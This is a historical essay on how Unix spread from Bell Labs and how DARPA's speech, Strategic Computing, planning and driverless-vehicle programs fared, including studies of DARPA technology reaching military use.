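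Most of the early counts of Unix installations come from the prefaces to the *UNIX Programmer's Manual*. Ritchie (1972) reported 10 for June 1972. In the third edition, Bell Labs reported 16 for February 1973, and in the fourth, more than 20 (Bell Labs, 1973). Thompson and Ritchie (1974) reported more than 50 in the manual but about 40 in a paper published a month later, probably because they had written the paper earlier. Living Internet quotes their figure of more than 600 for 1978. A preface written in 1984 and reprinted in *UNIX System Readings and Applications Volume 2* (1987) gives about 100,000.

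| Date | Unix installations |
|---|---|
| June 1972 | 10 |
| February 1973 | 16 |
| Later in 1973 | more than 20 |
| June 1974 | more than 50 |
| 1978 | more than 600 |
| 1984 | about 100,000 |

By the fourth edition of Unix, Berkley Tague's UNIX Support Group had taken over supplying it within Bell Labs. Before that, the Unix researchers had done their own development and customer service for about four years, whereas the transistor had a separate development team within months.

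The support group arrived at a good time. *The UNIX Operating System as a Base for Applications* (Luderer, Maranzano and Tague, 1978) notes that the C version appeared just as the telephone companies were starting to use minicomputers to administer and maintain their equipment. Cheaper and more reliable minicomputers had made some of these uses affordable for the first time, so Unix often did not have to replace an older system. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson, July 1974) lists two such uses: collecting trouble reports from switching machines, and recording and checking orders for telephone service. Unix was therefore in use in the telephone business within five years of its first version.

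The Bell System had more than 300 Unix systems by early 1978, according to *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (McIlroy, Pinson and Tague, 1978). Bell System projects had begun using Unix when only about five person-years of work had gone into it.

### Licenses without a software business

Thompson and Ritchie first described Unix publicly in October 1973, and their 1974 paper reached a much larger audience. But the 1956 consent decree barred AT&T from businesses other than telecommunications, so it could use Unix in its own work but could not run a software business that advertised, sold and supported it.

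AT&T licensed Unix instead. Universities paid a small fee and received the source code, so they could study and change the program. According to a notice in the 1974 manual, Bell Labs took no responsibility for how recipients used the material and had no obligation to help them. Ritchie reports in *The UNIX Time-sharing System* that the Sixth Edition, licensed by Western Electric, was the version most used outside the Bell System in 1978. By then there were more Unix systems outside the Bell System than inside it.

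The University of California at Berkeley produced the best-known modified version, the Berkeley Software Distribution. DARPA later paid to have TCP/IP added to it. Bell Labs also benefited from Berkeley's work. Its engineers Tom London and John Reiser had moved Unix to the VAX, a newer and more powerful Digital computer. According to McIlroy, almost all of the laboratories' later research systems descended from their version after Berkeley had modified it. Jack Morton had hoped that sharing the transistor would benefit Bell Labs in the same way.

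Until mid-1977 Unix ran only on the PDP-11 family. Ritchie and Steve Johnson then moved it to a very different computer, made by Interdata, using largely the same source code. The Seventh Edition, released in 1979, was the first portable version. Ritchie says that Unix's "real growth" began only after this, which is true in absolute numbers, but installations had already been doubling roughly once a year since 1972 and continued at about that rate until 1984. Portability probably kept the growth going because Unix no longer depended on one manufacturer's sales. By 1984 it ran on about 70 lines of computers.

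The support group released its first version for outside customers, System III, in 1982, and System V followed in 1983. The 1984 breakup ended the old restriction, so AT&T could market System V aggressively. The decree had probably slowed adoption by businesses that wanted a supplier to call when something went wrong. It probably helped at universities, because AT&T had no software sales to protect and little reason to keep the source code secret. The decree does not fully explain the low price, since AT&T could presumably have charged universities more. Unix spread despite the ban on selling it as a business, and about 1,400 universities and colleges had it by 1984.

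### Why the first lag was so short

Ritchie said in 1979 that Unix had come into wide use over the previous few years, but the evidence of wide use is stronger for 1984.

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Unix: idea (1969) | Demonstration (1969) | less than 1 year |
| Unix: demonstration (1969) | First use, by patent typists (second half of 1971) | about 2 years |
| Unix: demonstration (1969) | Use in telephone operations (by July 1974) | at most 5 years |
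| Unix: demonstration (1969) | Widespread use in universities (1979 to 1984) | 10 to 15 years |
| C: idea (1971) | Demonstration, Unix rewritten in C (summer 1973) | about 2 years |
| C: demonstration (1973) | Compilers from many suppliers (by 1985) | at most 12 years |

Unix came into use much faster than the transistor did, but it may have taken nearly as long to become widely used as the 16 years packet switching spent in research.

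The inventors of Unix built it for themselves. Thompson called his motives "selfish", since he wanted a good environment to work in. They used Unix every day, so they found its faults without a field trial and could fix them at once. McIlroy argued for pipes from 1970 to 1972. When Thompson agreed, he added them and adapted several programs in one night, and the next day everyone in the group was trying combinations of programs. This advantage came mostly from the subject, because programmers can use their own programming tools, while the physicists who invented the transistor did not run telephone lines. Bell Labs contributed by letting the group choose a project that its managers didn't particularly want.

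Unix, like any software, cost almost nothing to copy. Every copy was identical to the original, whereas Western Electric had needed years to learn to make transistors that behaved alike. The computer was the expensive part. A later version of *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* puts the cost of suitable hardware at as little as $40,000. Bell Labs already had several hundred minicomputers by the early 1970s, though presumably many of them could not run Unix.

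Nobody outside the company had to approve Unix, whereas AT&T needed the FCC's permission to open a cellular system. The patent department could decide for itself to try Unix for typing. The Unix group did need money from its own managers, but more than one director at Bell Labs could approve it. In a smaller laboratory, Morgan's refusal might have ended the project, or at least kept it on a borrowed machine.

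A failure also did little harm. If Unix crashed in 1971, three typists might lose a few hours' work. In the telephone companies, a crash might delay a report or an order, but it would not normally cut off calls. The preface to *UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1978), a journal issue on the system and its uses, notes that none of the applications in the issue controlled switching in real time. The risk was low because of what people used Unix for, not because it was software. The No. 1 ESS exchange also ran on software, but it had to keep a whole town's telephones working, and it took far longer to reach service. Bell Labs could find a low-risk first use more easily because a nearby department had a suitable problem.

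Multics shows that these advantages were not enough by themselves. It was also software, needed no regulator's permission, and had many of the same Bell Labs researchers among its builders and users. Yet after several years it still could not serve the laboratories at a reasonable cost. It was much more ambitious than Unix, and three organizations in different places were building it. Ritchie thinks this division explains why nobody gave Multics a convenient command for redirecting output. Bell Labs wrote the input and output code, and MIT wrote the part that read users' commands, so neither group thought of changing both. Thompson controlled both parts of Unix, and once he had the idea, the change took him about an hour.

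## DARPA artificial intelligence programs that missed their dates, 1971 to 2011

DARPA set target dates for several of its artificial intelligence programs, while research at Bell Labs, including Unix, had no schedule. DARPA wanted computers to understand spoken sentences by 1976. In 1983 it began a ten-year program to produce a robot scout for the Army, an electronic copilot for the Air Force and planning software for the Navy.

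The speech program met its numerical targets on time, but the public waited another 21 years for software that could take dictation at a normal speaking pace. The scout and the copilot never entered service. The Navy was using some of its planning software within four years.

### A thousand words by 1976

In 1971 a study group led by Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed targets for a five-year program called Speech Understanding Research. A system should accept connected speech, in which words run together, from many speakers. It should know 1,000 words, misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and need about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. It could use an artificial grammar and be limited to a single narrow subject. Only errors of meaning counted, so a system could mishear "the" as "a" and still pass if it responded correctly.

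According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, the contracts went to Carnegie Mellon, the System Development Corporation and BBN, which had built the ARPANET's switching computers. The usual estimate of the total cost is about $15 million.

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy did best. Its designers combined the grammar, the vocabulary and the possible pronunciations of each word in advance into one network of about 15,000 points. Each point stood for a speech sound and was linked to the sounds that could come next, so every complete path was one way of pronouncing an allowed sentence.

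Harpy cut each recording into short segments and compared them with stored sound patterns. It scored each path by how well its sounds matched the segments so far. Following every path would have taken far too long, so after each segment Harpy kept only the paths that scored nearly as well as the best one. At the end, it traced the best path backward to find the words.

Suppose the network allows only "show me papers", "show me reports" and "list papers". The opening "sh" matches the first two sentences much better than the third, so Harpy drops "list papers". It then only has to choose between "papers" and "reports". If a cough hides the start of that word, Harpy keeps both paths until later sounds distinguish them. Harpy can't return to a path it has dropped, so it fails if a bad early match makes it drop the right one.

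Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5 percent of sentences from five speakers. It needed about 28 million instructions to process each second of speech. That was less than a tenth of the allowance, but a computer running a million instructions per second would still have taken 28 seconds. Each new speaker had to read about 20 training sentences aloud, and the grammar allowed an average of only about 33 words at each point in a sentence.

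DARPA stopped funding speech research in 1976 anyway. In *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's later AI program, Roland and Shiman (2002) write that DARPA director George Heilmeier cut the funding drastically because the work had failed to achieve its benchmarks. That seems to conflict with Harpy's results, which KubeDojo also counts as meeting the final specifications. The most likely explanation is that Heilmeier wanted a practical application, which the targets had not covered. He insisted on practical applications in every program, and a slow machine that understood artificial sentences about one subject had no obvious military user.

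Dragon NaturallySpeaking, released in 1997, was the first widely sold software for continuous dictation on any subject. James Baker, who co-founded the company behind it, had built an earlier recognizer called Dragon at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. But DARPA's program deserves only part of the credit, because IBM, which was not one of the program's contractors, developed much of the statistical method that later recognizers used, and home computers had also become far faster.

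### A schedule for everything at once

Robert Kahn, who had designed TCP/IP with Vinton Cerf, became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979. He believed that computer chips, parallel computers (which use many processors at once) and artificial intelligence were all close to major advances. In 1982 he proposed a large program to develop them together and expected military uses to follow. He would not say exactly which uses or when, and liked to argue that asking him to do so was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out.

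Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, liked the proposal but did not think Congress would pay for it in that form. He wanted military products with deadlines. Good Science Project argues in a later commentary that Cooper understood how uncertain the research was but thought DARPA needed this kind of pitch to get a larger computing budget. Congress was worried about Japan's Fifth Generation program, which had similar aims. DARPA published its Strategic Computing plan in October 1983 and proposed to spend about $600 million in the first phase. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion on the program.

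The plan included a pyramid diagram, with better chips at the bottom that would make faster computers possible. These computers would run general software for vision, speech, written language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules supplied by human experts. The scout, the copilot and the naval planner were near the top and would use all the layers below them. A separate chart showed every layer advancing at the same time from 1984 to 1993.

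DARPA assumed it could predict research well enough for engineers to design a vehicle around computers and software that did not exist yet. Roland and Shiman doubt this made sense. Research that was certain to deliver the new parts on time was not very ambitious, and if delivery was uncertain, the engineers needed substitutes and would end up building with what they could already buy.

The risk also grows with the number of parts. If a vehicle needs five new parts, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

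The timing of the contracts made matters worse. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the scout, got its contract in August 1984. Most of the researchers who were to supply its vision software got theirs between January and August 1985, and three groups waited until 1986. DARPA also added a public demonstration in May 1985, so Martin Marietta bought most of its components off the shelf.

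### The robot scout

The scout, which DARPA called the Autonomous Land Vehicle, was to cover 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour. It would plan its route, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second. Ordinary computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million, so even the low estimate was at least 250 times their speed.

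Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official in charge of the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". When they objected, he settled for a slower schedule that he considered too easy, though the researchers still thought it was too hard.

| Demonstration | Requirement | Result |
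|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow 1 km of fairly straight paved road, driving blind for up to a quarter of it | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, 870 of them by sight |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on straight road, take a sharp curve, turn around and return | Passed, with some erratic driving |
| November 1987 | Average 10 km/h, reach 20 km/h and avoid obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h, reached 20 km/h, and steered around trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

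The vehicle passed all three tests but was still a long way from scouting open country. Following a road proved much harder than expected. Low autumn sun glittered on pebbles in the asphalt and confused the camera, and shadows and repair patches also caused trouble. One program for finding the road failed on hills, another on curves, and a third that could handle both ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

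The dates encouraged Martin Marietta to choose whatever would pass the next test. For example, it used a program that assumed the ground was flat, which was fast and good enough for the test road. DARPA had also meant the company to share the vehicle with university researchers as a test bed. But in the two months before one demonstration, the company ran more than 400 tests of its own, and outsiders had little chance to try risky software on the vehicle.

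In the summer of 1987, the vehicle drove itself cross-country for the first time, around gullies and bushes, on a route it had planned from a digital map. The day after a successful run that November, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the company's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and canceled the vehicle in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

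The Army had no requirement for a robot scout, so it did not push for the vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target.

Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile built its own vehicle, Navlab, from a Chevrolet van. Its researchers had no public demonstrations to prepare for, and in early tests they ran the van at ten centimeters a second while they experimented. The university kept working on it after DARPA canceled the scout. A successor, funded by a later program that the Army supported, drove at up to 62 miles an hour on highways. It used neural networks, which learn from examples, an approach Strategic Computing had largely disregarded. Driverless cars reached the public only after DARPA's Grand Challenge races, which began in 2004.

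### The copilot and the naval planners

The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems, covering the mission plan, the condition of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and conversation with the pilot. By 1993, DARPA aimed to have expert systems that could simulate 100 seconds of real time in 20 seconds, so that a pilot could see where a choice might lead before making it.

In February 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies added their own money because they hoped to win the contract for the next fighter. Texas Instruments produced a speech recognizer with a 200-word vocabulary, which pilots tested in F-16s. DARPA canceled the program after it produced some useful components but no complete copilot.

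The naval program did better. DARPA and the Navy set up a test room near the operational headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. FRESH, the first of five planned expert systems, tracked which ships were ready and helped assign them to tasks. The developers installed a prototype in June 1986. By 1987 the Navy was using FRESH routinely, and the system took 90 minutes to do work that took the staff about 15 hours.

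The rest of the schedule slipped. Work on the second system began in August 1987, almost a year late, and work on the other three did not begin until 1988. Roland and Shiman conclude that the battle management work gave the Navy two useful expert systems.

A related system for the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* impressed the Navy in 1986 but could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon had no security clearances, so they had to test it on made-up data and guess what the real data looked like.

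FRESH's task was much easier than the scout's because it received messages and records and did not have to interpret camera images. The staff could also check its work and carry on without it if it failed, as could the typists who first used Unix.

### Which parts met their targets

The applications depended on general software that advanced at very different speeds. Speech research did well after DARPA resumed it. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognized 1,000 words of continuous speech with 95 percent accuracy, although it took ten times as long to process the speech as the speaker took to say it. By the end of the program, researchers had met the target of 10,000 words from any speaker. Research on written language also met or exceeded its goals.

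Parallel computers made rapid progress too. A draft of the plan had called for a machine with 1,000 processors in 1987, and that April the company Thinking Machines introduced one with about 65,000 simple processors.

Vision and expert systems fell furthest short. DARPA had hoped that faster computers would let programs interpret camera images. The new machines could handle the data, but nobody knew how to write a program that interpreted it reliably in changing conditions. DARPA also paid two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build a general expert system that others could adapt to any task. Neither delivered a product with all the features it had promised, so the application teams had to write their own expert systems.

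### DART and Siri

In November 1989 a military exercise exposed serious weaknesses in how the armed forces planned the movement of troops and supplies. According to Wikipedia's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the companies BBN and ISX showed officers an early version of a planning program called DART in July 1990. After a formal proposal that November, they built a working prototype in eight weeks. The military's transportation command received it as Operation Desert Storm began in January 1991. DART helped planners check quickly whether a transport plan was feasible and change it if it wasn't.

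Admirers often say that DART repaid DARPA's spending on artificial intelligence, but they differ on which spending they mean. Roland and Shiman report that DART "is said to have" justified all the AI spending in Strategic Computing through its contribution to the Gulf War. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* attributes to DARPA the larger claim that DART more than repaid 30 years of investment. Wikipedia dates the repayment to 1995.

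DARPA had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and none of these accounts includes a calculation. A convincing calculation would compare the cost of moving the same forces with and without the program. There is much stronger evidence that DART was useful and ready very quickly than there is for how much money it saved.

In 2003 DARPA began paying SRI International, the former Stanford Research Institute, to lead a program called CALO, for "Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes". CALO was meant to be an office assistant that could arrange meetings, sort email, prepare documents and learn its user's habits without a programmer's help. The program ran for about five years and cost roughly $150 million by the usual estimate, but CALO never became an ordinary office tool.

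In 2007 SRI set up a company, Siri, to sell a simpler assistant. One of its founders, Adam Cheyer, had been CALO's chief architect. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. People could ask it aloud for a restaurant table or a weather report, and it responded using other companies' online services. Siri reached the public partly by leaving out the hardest part of CALO's goal, which was to learn how its user worked. Its speech recognition came from Nuance, which by then owned Dragon's software.

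| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Speech targets set (1971) | Harpy meets them (1976) | 5 years |
| Harpy meets its targets (1976) | Continuous dictation software on sale (1997) | 21 years |
| Strategic Computing plan (October 1983) | Navy's routine use of FRESH (1987) | about 4 years |
| DART shown to officers (July 1990) | Use in the Gulf War (January 1991) | about 6 months |
| CALO begins (2003) | Siri app (February 2010) | about 7 years |
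| CALO begins (2003) | Siri built into the iPhone (October 2011) | about 8 years |

### Deadlines, knowledge and later payoffs

DARPA arguably set deadlines for things nobody yet knew how to do. Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, takes roughly this view and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Jacob Schwartz, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989, agreed. He compared pursuing artificial intelligence with the methods of the day to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers would not help.

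The differences within Strategic Computing support this reading. Speech and vision research had the same sponsor over the same ten years and suffered from the same changes of leadership, but only speech met its targets. Speech researchers already had statistical methods that improved with more data and faster computers, while vision researchers had nothing comparable. Japan's Fifth Generation program had different managers but still did not overtake the United States in artificial intelligence.

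Money and management may explain some of the failures, though. Federal budget cuts left the parallel computing work with $24 million in 1986, when its manager had hoped for as much as $40 million. Kahn and Cooper had both left by the end of 1985, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program. They conclude that the program failed mainly because nobody managed to connect its parts. DARPA commissioned their history but then withdrew its support and never gave them full access to its records, so they had some reason to be annoyed with the agency. But their account of the missing connections rests on contract dates and test results as well as interviews.

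The other reading is that the programs trained people and built tools that became useful later under other owners. By DARPA's own estimate, Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees by the fall of 1988. Navlab outlasted the scout, and Baker and Cheyer went from DARPA research to products that people bought. But this reading is easy to support with chosen examples, because almost any large program will have had a few participants who later succeeded. Thinking Machines, one of Strategic Computing's best-known companies, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

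Both readings can be true, since one explains the missed dates and the other concerns what the money bought. To test the first, a historian could find out when anyone first reached each missed target, and whether that required an idea or a computer that did not exist at the deadline. If another group had reached the target on time using what was known then, DARPA's management would be the more likely cause of the delay.

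Testing the second would require tracing the software and staff of later products back to their sources, and comparing researchers DARPA funded with similar ones it did not. IBM's work on speech suggests that dictation software would have arrived without DARPA, though perhaps later.

Dated milestones helped Cooper sell the program and gave managers a way to stop weak projects. They worked badly for the scout. A public failure would have been damaging, so the builders prepared for the test instead of working on the general problem. Stephen Squires, who managed the parallel computers, used stages instead of dates. A new idea could easily get a small sum, but it got more only if a prototype worked and looked likely to work at a larger size. This method did not guarantee good choices. In 1993 congressional investigators criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware while the software for parallel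 machines was still primitive.

A short deadline did not harm DART, whose builders already had most of the methods they needed and had a user waiting. Under Mervin Kelly's rule at Bell Labs that a development project should not begin until the knowledge for it exists, DART could have gone ahead on a strict schedule, while the scout's vision system would have stayed in research without a deadline.

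## How often DARPA's results reached military use

DARPA's AI programs are too few to show how often the agency's work reaches the armed services. Richardson (2001) tried to measure this in *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, written for the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. Of 18 programs that DARPA began in about fiscal year 1991, 12 had transitioned by 2001, meaning they had reached a fielded system or a major development program.

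DARPA paid for that study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 later programs but gives no success rate, because the auditors could not rely on DARPA's own account of what happened to them.

### A list of 124 successes

Richardson and two colleagues searched DARPA's records and more than 25 documents, and listed 124 unclassified products that had reached the military services in forty years. The main text gives the rate as 1.6 a year. This must be an error, since 124 products in 40 years is about 3 a year, which is also the rate given in a summary from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. About 50 of the products date from the 1990s, or 5 a year, compared with about 2.5 a year in the previous three decades.

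The apparent doubling of DARPA's pace may be due to poor early records. Contractors often passed results on to the services without mentioning who had paid for the research, and the program managers who knew the history had left. DARPA (1997), an earlier survey of the agency's successes, had the same problem. Much of the list comes from that survey, and its acknowledgments thank a James Richardson, probably the same person, so the two counts are not independent.

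The list also has some generous entries. It includes Bell Labs' Unix, and it includes the canceled Pilot's Associate because some of that copilot's techniques went into the F-22 fighter program. One Navy navigation satellite system seems to appear twice under different names. The true number could therefore be higher or lower than 124, and the list leaves out the failures.

### The programs of 1991

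Richardson's team looked for every program DARPA started in 1991 and followed each one to its end, so that the failures would be included. They chose 1991 because there had been time for results to appear and people could still remember what happened. They deliberately left out one program, an anti-drug effort that soon moved to the Justice Department.

The resulting rate of 67 percent surprised them, because they had expected about 25 percent. One figure they had for comparison was a projection of 33 percent for the Technology Reinvestment Project, in which DARPA and companies shared the cost of developing technology for both military and civilian customers. The other figure came from a study of how often companies' development projects succeed commercially, which suggested 18 to 25 percent for projects of this kind.

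Richardson offers two explanations for the high rate. First, 1991 was an unusual year, with five programs designed specifically to get technology into military equipment and four consortia in which DARPA worked with companies or universities. Seven of these nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. Second, the team searched more thoroughly than before. Their earlier list of successes from the 1990s included only half of the successes they found by following the 1991 programs.

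The comparison with industry also overstates DARPA's advantage, because a DARPA program counted as a success if even one of its products reached the services. A program to put ceramic parts into military machines counted as a success, although only three of its 14 projects had reached the field by 2001. Counted by project, its success rate would be 21 percent, close to the rate expected from the industry figures. The sample of 18 programs is also small. Even if they were typical of DARPA, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of programs that succeeded would run from about 41 to 87 percent.

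Counting major development programs as successes seems to make less difference. By the study's own labels, only five of the 50 products from the 1990s had gone into a development program rather than a fielded system. The same was true of at most two of the 12 successes from 1991, and excluding both would leave 10 successes out of 18. But the labels are inconsistent, since they describe a metal composite for the F-22 as fielded, while the study elsewhere calls the F-22 a development program.

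Of the six programs that did not succeed, one was still in research, and three lacked a clear objective, a transition plan and much interest from the military services. In another, DARPA spent about $69 million on thin sheets of synthetic diamond that carry heat away from electronics. The sheets worked, and their price fell from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the services would have had to redesign their existing systems to use them, and overheating was not a serious enough problem to justify the expense.

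### Three routes into service

Thirty of the 50 products from the 1990s went straight from DARPA to a military buyer, who paid to put them into service. The M16 rifle had taken this route in the 1960s. DARPA bought 1,000 of an early version for about $500,000 and had troops try them in Vietnam, though it had no part in designing the rifle. The Army had already rejected the rifle and changed its position only after good reports from the trial and pressure from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara.

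Companies developed another 15 products partly with their own money because they also hoped for civilian customers. For example, DARPA paid for infrared sensors that work without refrigeration, which made night vision cheaper and lighter. When military orders shrank after the Cold War, the civilian market kept the manufacturers interested, and Cadillac offered the sensors as an option on one of its cars.

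The last five went to a military service's laboratory, which developed them further before a buyer took over. Richardson rated the importance of every product on a three-point scale. Thirteen of the 15 that went through industry earned the middle rating, compared with 13 of the 30 that went straight to a buyer and none of the five that went to a laboratory. No product from the 1990s earned the top rating. The ratings are the team's opinion, and a product could earn the middle rating through widespread use, which favors products with a civilian market.

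Nearly 90 percent of the successful products had reached at least the stage of a prototype tested in realistic conditions before they left DARPA. Richardson recommends building prototypes, but the team did not find out how many failed products had reached the same stage. If 90 percent of those had too, prototypes made no difference, a possibility the study acknowledges.

### How long the 1991 programs took

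The 67 percent includes every program that reached the services, however long it took. The case studies at the back of Richardson's report give a starting date and a date of use or adoption for seven of the 12 successes, which is enough to calculate how long those seven took.

| Program | Start | First dated use or adoption | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software | February 1991 | DART used in the Gulf War, early 1991 | 0 years |
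| Add-on armor | Fall 1990 | Fitted to 75 Marine Corps vehicles | less than 90 days |
| Lasers for optical links | 1991 | First commercial sale, 1996 | 5 years |
| SPEAKeasy radio | 1991 | Navy decides to use the technology, 1997 | 6 years |
| Shipboard computing | 1991 | Included in design guidance for a Navy weapons system, 1998 | 7 years |
| Superconducting electronics | 1991 | First components fielded, about 1999 to 2000 | 8 to 9 years |
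| High-definition displays | April 1989 | First display delivered for an Army tank upgrade, March 1999 | 10 years |

The seven lags range from zero to ten years, and the other five successes have no firm date. Only four of the seven dates are for something the military had received. The other three are for a commercial sale, a decision to adopt and a design document. The date for superconducting electronics is also uncertain, because the Air Force had decided by 1996 to refit a type of aircraft with equipment that included it.

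The two shortest lags don't show how long it takes to develop something new. DART was already in use when its program officially began. The armor combined a ceramic and metal composite with a fabric that fastens like Velcro, both of which DARPA had already funded. After the Pentagon asked for protection against Iraqi artillery, DARPA had the armor kits on the vehicles within three months, though too late for the fighting.

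The study understates the longest lags because it ended in 2001, so a program begun in 1991 could not show a lag of more than ten years. Richardson cites earlier records in which products took five to twenty years from their start at DARPA to a fielded system. A former head of DARPA's materials division put the figure for new materials at 15 to 20 years. DARPA conceded in 1997 that new capabilities had entered the forces relatively slowly.

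### When the program manager leaves

Fifteen years is several times longer than a DARPA program manager stays. Richardson found that most successful products had a champion, usually the program manager, who kept looking for a buyer. Richardson concluded that high turnover made transition harder. Companies in the Technology Reinvestment Project complained that new managers cared more about programs they had started than about those they had inherited. Managers could also spend a year of a four-year term choosing a contractor and negotiating the contract, and they often ran ten to fifteen projects at once.

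Whether a DARPA result reached military use could depend on one person. SPEAKeasy was a radio that used software to do the work of several different military radios. A new DARPA director ended the program 30 months early. The Army said it had no money to continue, and the Air Force wanted a finished product. The program might well have failed if its manager had not happened to describe the radio to a Pentagon official at a retirement event. The official set up a working group, and in December 1997 the Pentagon in effect ordered all the services to adopt the design.

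Richardson wanted DARPA to keep turnover, which brings in people who know the latest research. The study recommends matching each manager's term to the expected length of the program and rewarding managers for transitions. Its evidence on turnover comes mostly from interviews, and it does not compare programs that kept one manager with programs that changed managers. Turnover probably harms transition, but the study does not show by how much.

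### What GAO could not measure

GAO looked at programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. DARPA did not define or assess transition consistently across programs, and the Defense Department had no standard definition. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes a program to keep algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended.

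Even with a clear definition, the data would be incomplete. In 2013 GAO reported on Pentagon programs for moving technology into service and found that most stopped tracking projects after handing them over, so it was unknown whether anyone benefited. GAO was able to calculate a rate for the Pentagon's Rapid Innovation Program, in which half of 44 completed projects had reached a military user or a development program. That rate is not a fair standard for DARPA, because DARPA deliberately takes on riskier work.

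GAO could not measure the whole group, so it chose ten programs at random and looked for what had helped them. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand and a connection to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a program began. The other two, which appeared later, were achieving clearly defined technical goals and working with a partner who could take the result further.

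Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, but the first factor, customer demand, fits the AI programs of the 1980s, since the Navy wanted its planning software and the Army had not asked for a robot scout. Richardson also judged that about three-quarters of the products from the 1990s had answered a customer's request. But demand predicts a product's importance less well than it predicts transition. The study gives its top rating to only six products in DARPA's history, and two of them, stealth and the internet, began as ideas that DARPA had to promote to doubtful customers. Requiring demand from the start would probably have raised DARPA's transition rate but prevented it from developing stealth aircraft.

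GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority, gave its managers little training in it and did not regularly assess their plans for it. According to Inside Defense, GAO also criticized DARPA for not fully accepting transition as a natural extension of innovation. The Defense Department replied that transition was a "key focus" and that several of GAO's findings misrepresented how DARPA worked. It pointed out that in 2013 the agency's director had told a special office to help program managers with transition.

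GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its regular program reviews, give its managers more training and publish more technical data from finished programs. The Defense Department partly agreed with the first two recommendations but would not require DARPA to follow them, and it rejected the third. It argued that training tailored to each program suited managers who stayed only a few years. More training might not have achieved much by itself, since GAO had warned in 2006 that new transition procedures might not help unless the department also changed people's incentives. In June 2018 DARPA said it planned no further action, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

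## The DARPA Grand Challenges and driverless cars, 2004 to 2026

DARPA usually chooses research teams and pays them while they work. For its desert races for driverless vehicles, it instead offered a cash prize and paid only the winner. In March 2004, no vehicle drove more than about 7 miles of the 142-mile course. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

The first driverless taxi service open to the general public started in Phoenix 15 years after the second race. The cars had to handle rare events that a race seldom includes, and nobody could measure their safety until they had driven millions of miles.

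### Two races in the desert

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. Congress had also given DARPA the power to award prizes. DARPA (2006) told Congress that it had decided in 2003 to use this power to speed up work on self-driving vehicles.

The first race offered $1 million to the fastest vehicle to complete the course in under 10 hours. Fifteen vehicles competed on March 13, 2004, and none won the prize. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went furthest before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another crashed into a fence, and some did not move at all.

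DARPA doubled the prize for the second race. Vehicles had to drive themselves the whole way with nobody aboard, and teams could not charge their expenses to a government contract. DARPA closed the area in July 2005 and revealed the exact route only two hours before the start, so teams could not prepare for a particular stretch of road. By contrast, the builders of the Autonomous Land Vehicle, DARPA's robot scout of the 1980s, had been able to tune their software to a known test road.

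Applications rose from 106 to 195, with 160 from new teams. DARPA watched videos, visited 118 teams and held an eight-day qualifying event, then let 23 vehicles start on October 8, 2005. The course had more than 50 sharp turns and ended with a steep, narrow pass beside a sheer drop. All but one of the vehicles went farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

| Team | Average speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
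| Stanford Racing | 19.1 mph | Won $2 million in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 mph | Finished about 11 minutes behind |
| Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 mph | Finished |
| Gray Team | 17.5 mph | Finished |
| TerraMax (Oshkosh Truck) | 10.2 mph | Finished the next day, over the time limit |

### How the winner found the road

Stanford's vehicle, Stanley, was an ordinary Volkswagen with sensors on its roof and six computers in its trunk. According to Thrun's paper *Stanley*, DARPA gave every team a route file listing 2,935 points, with the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit along the way. The car therefore did not have to plan a route, but it still had to find the road within the corridor and avoid obstacles at speed.

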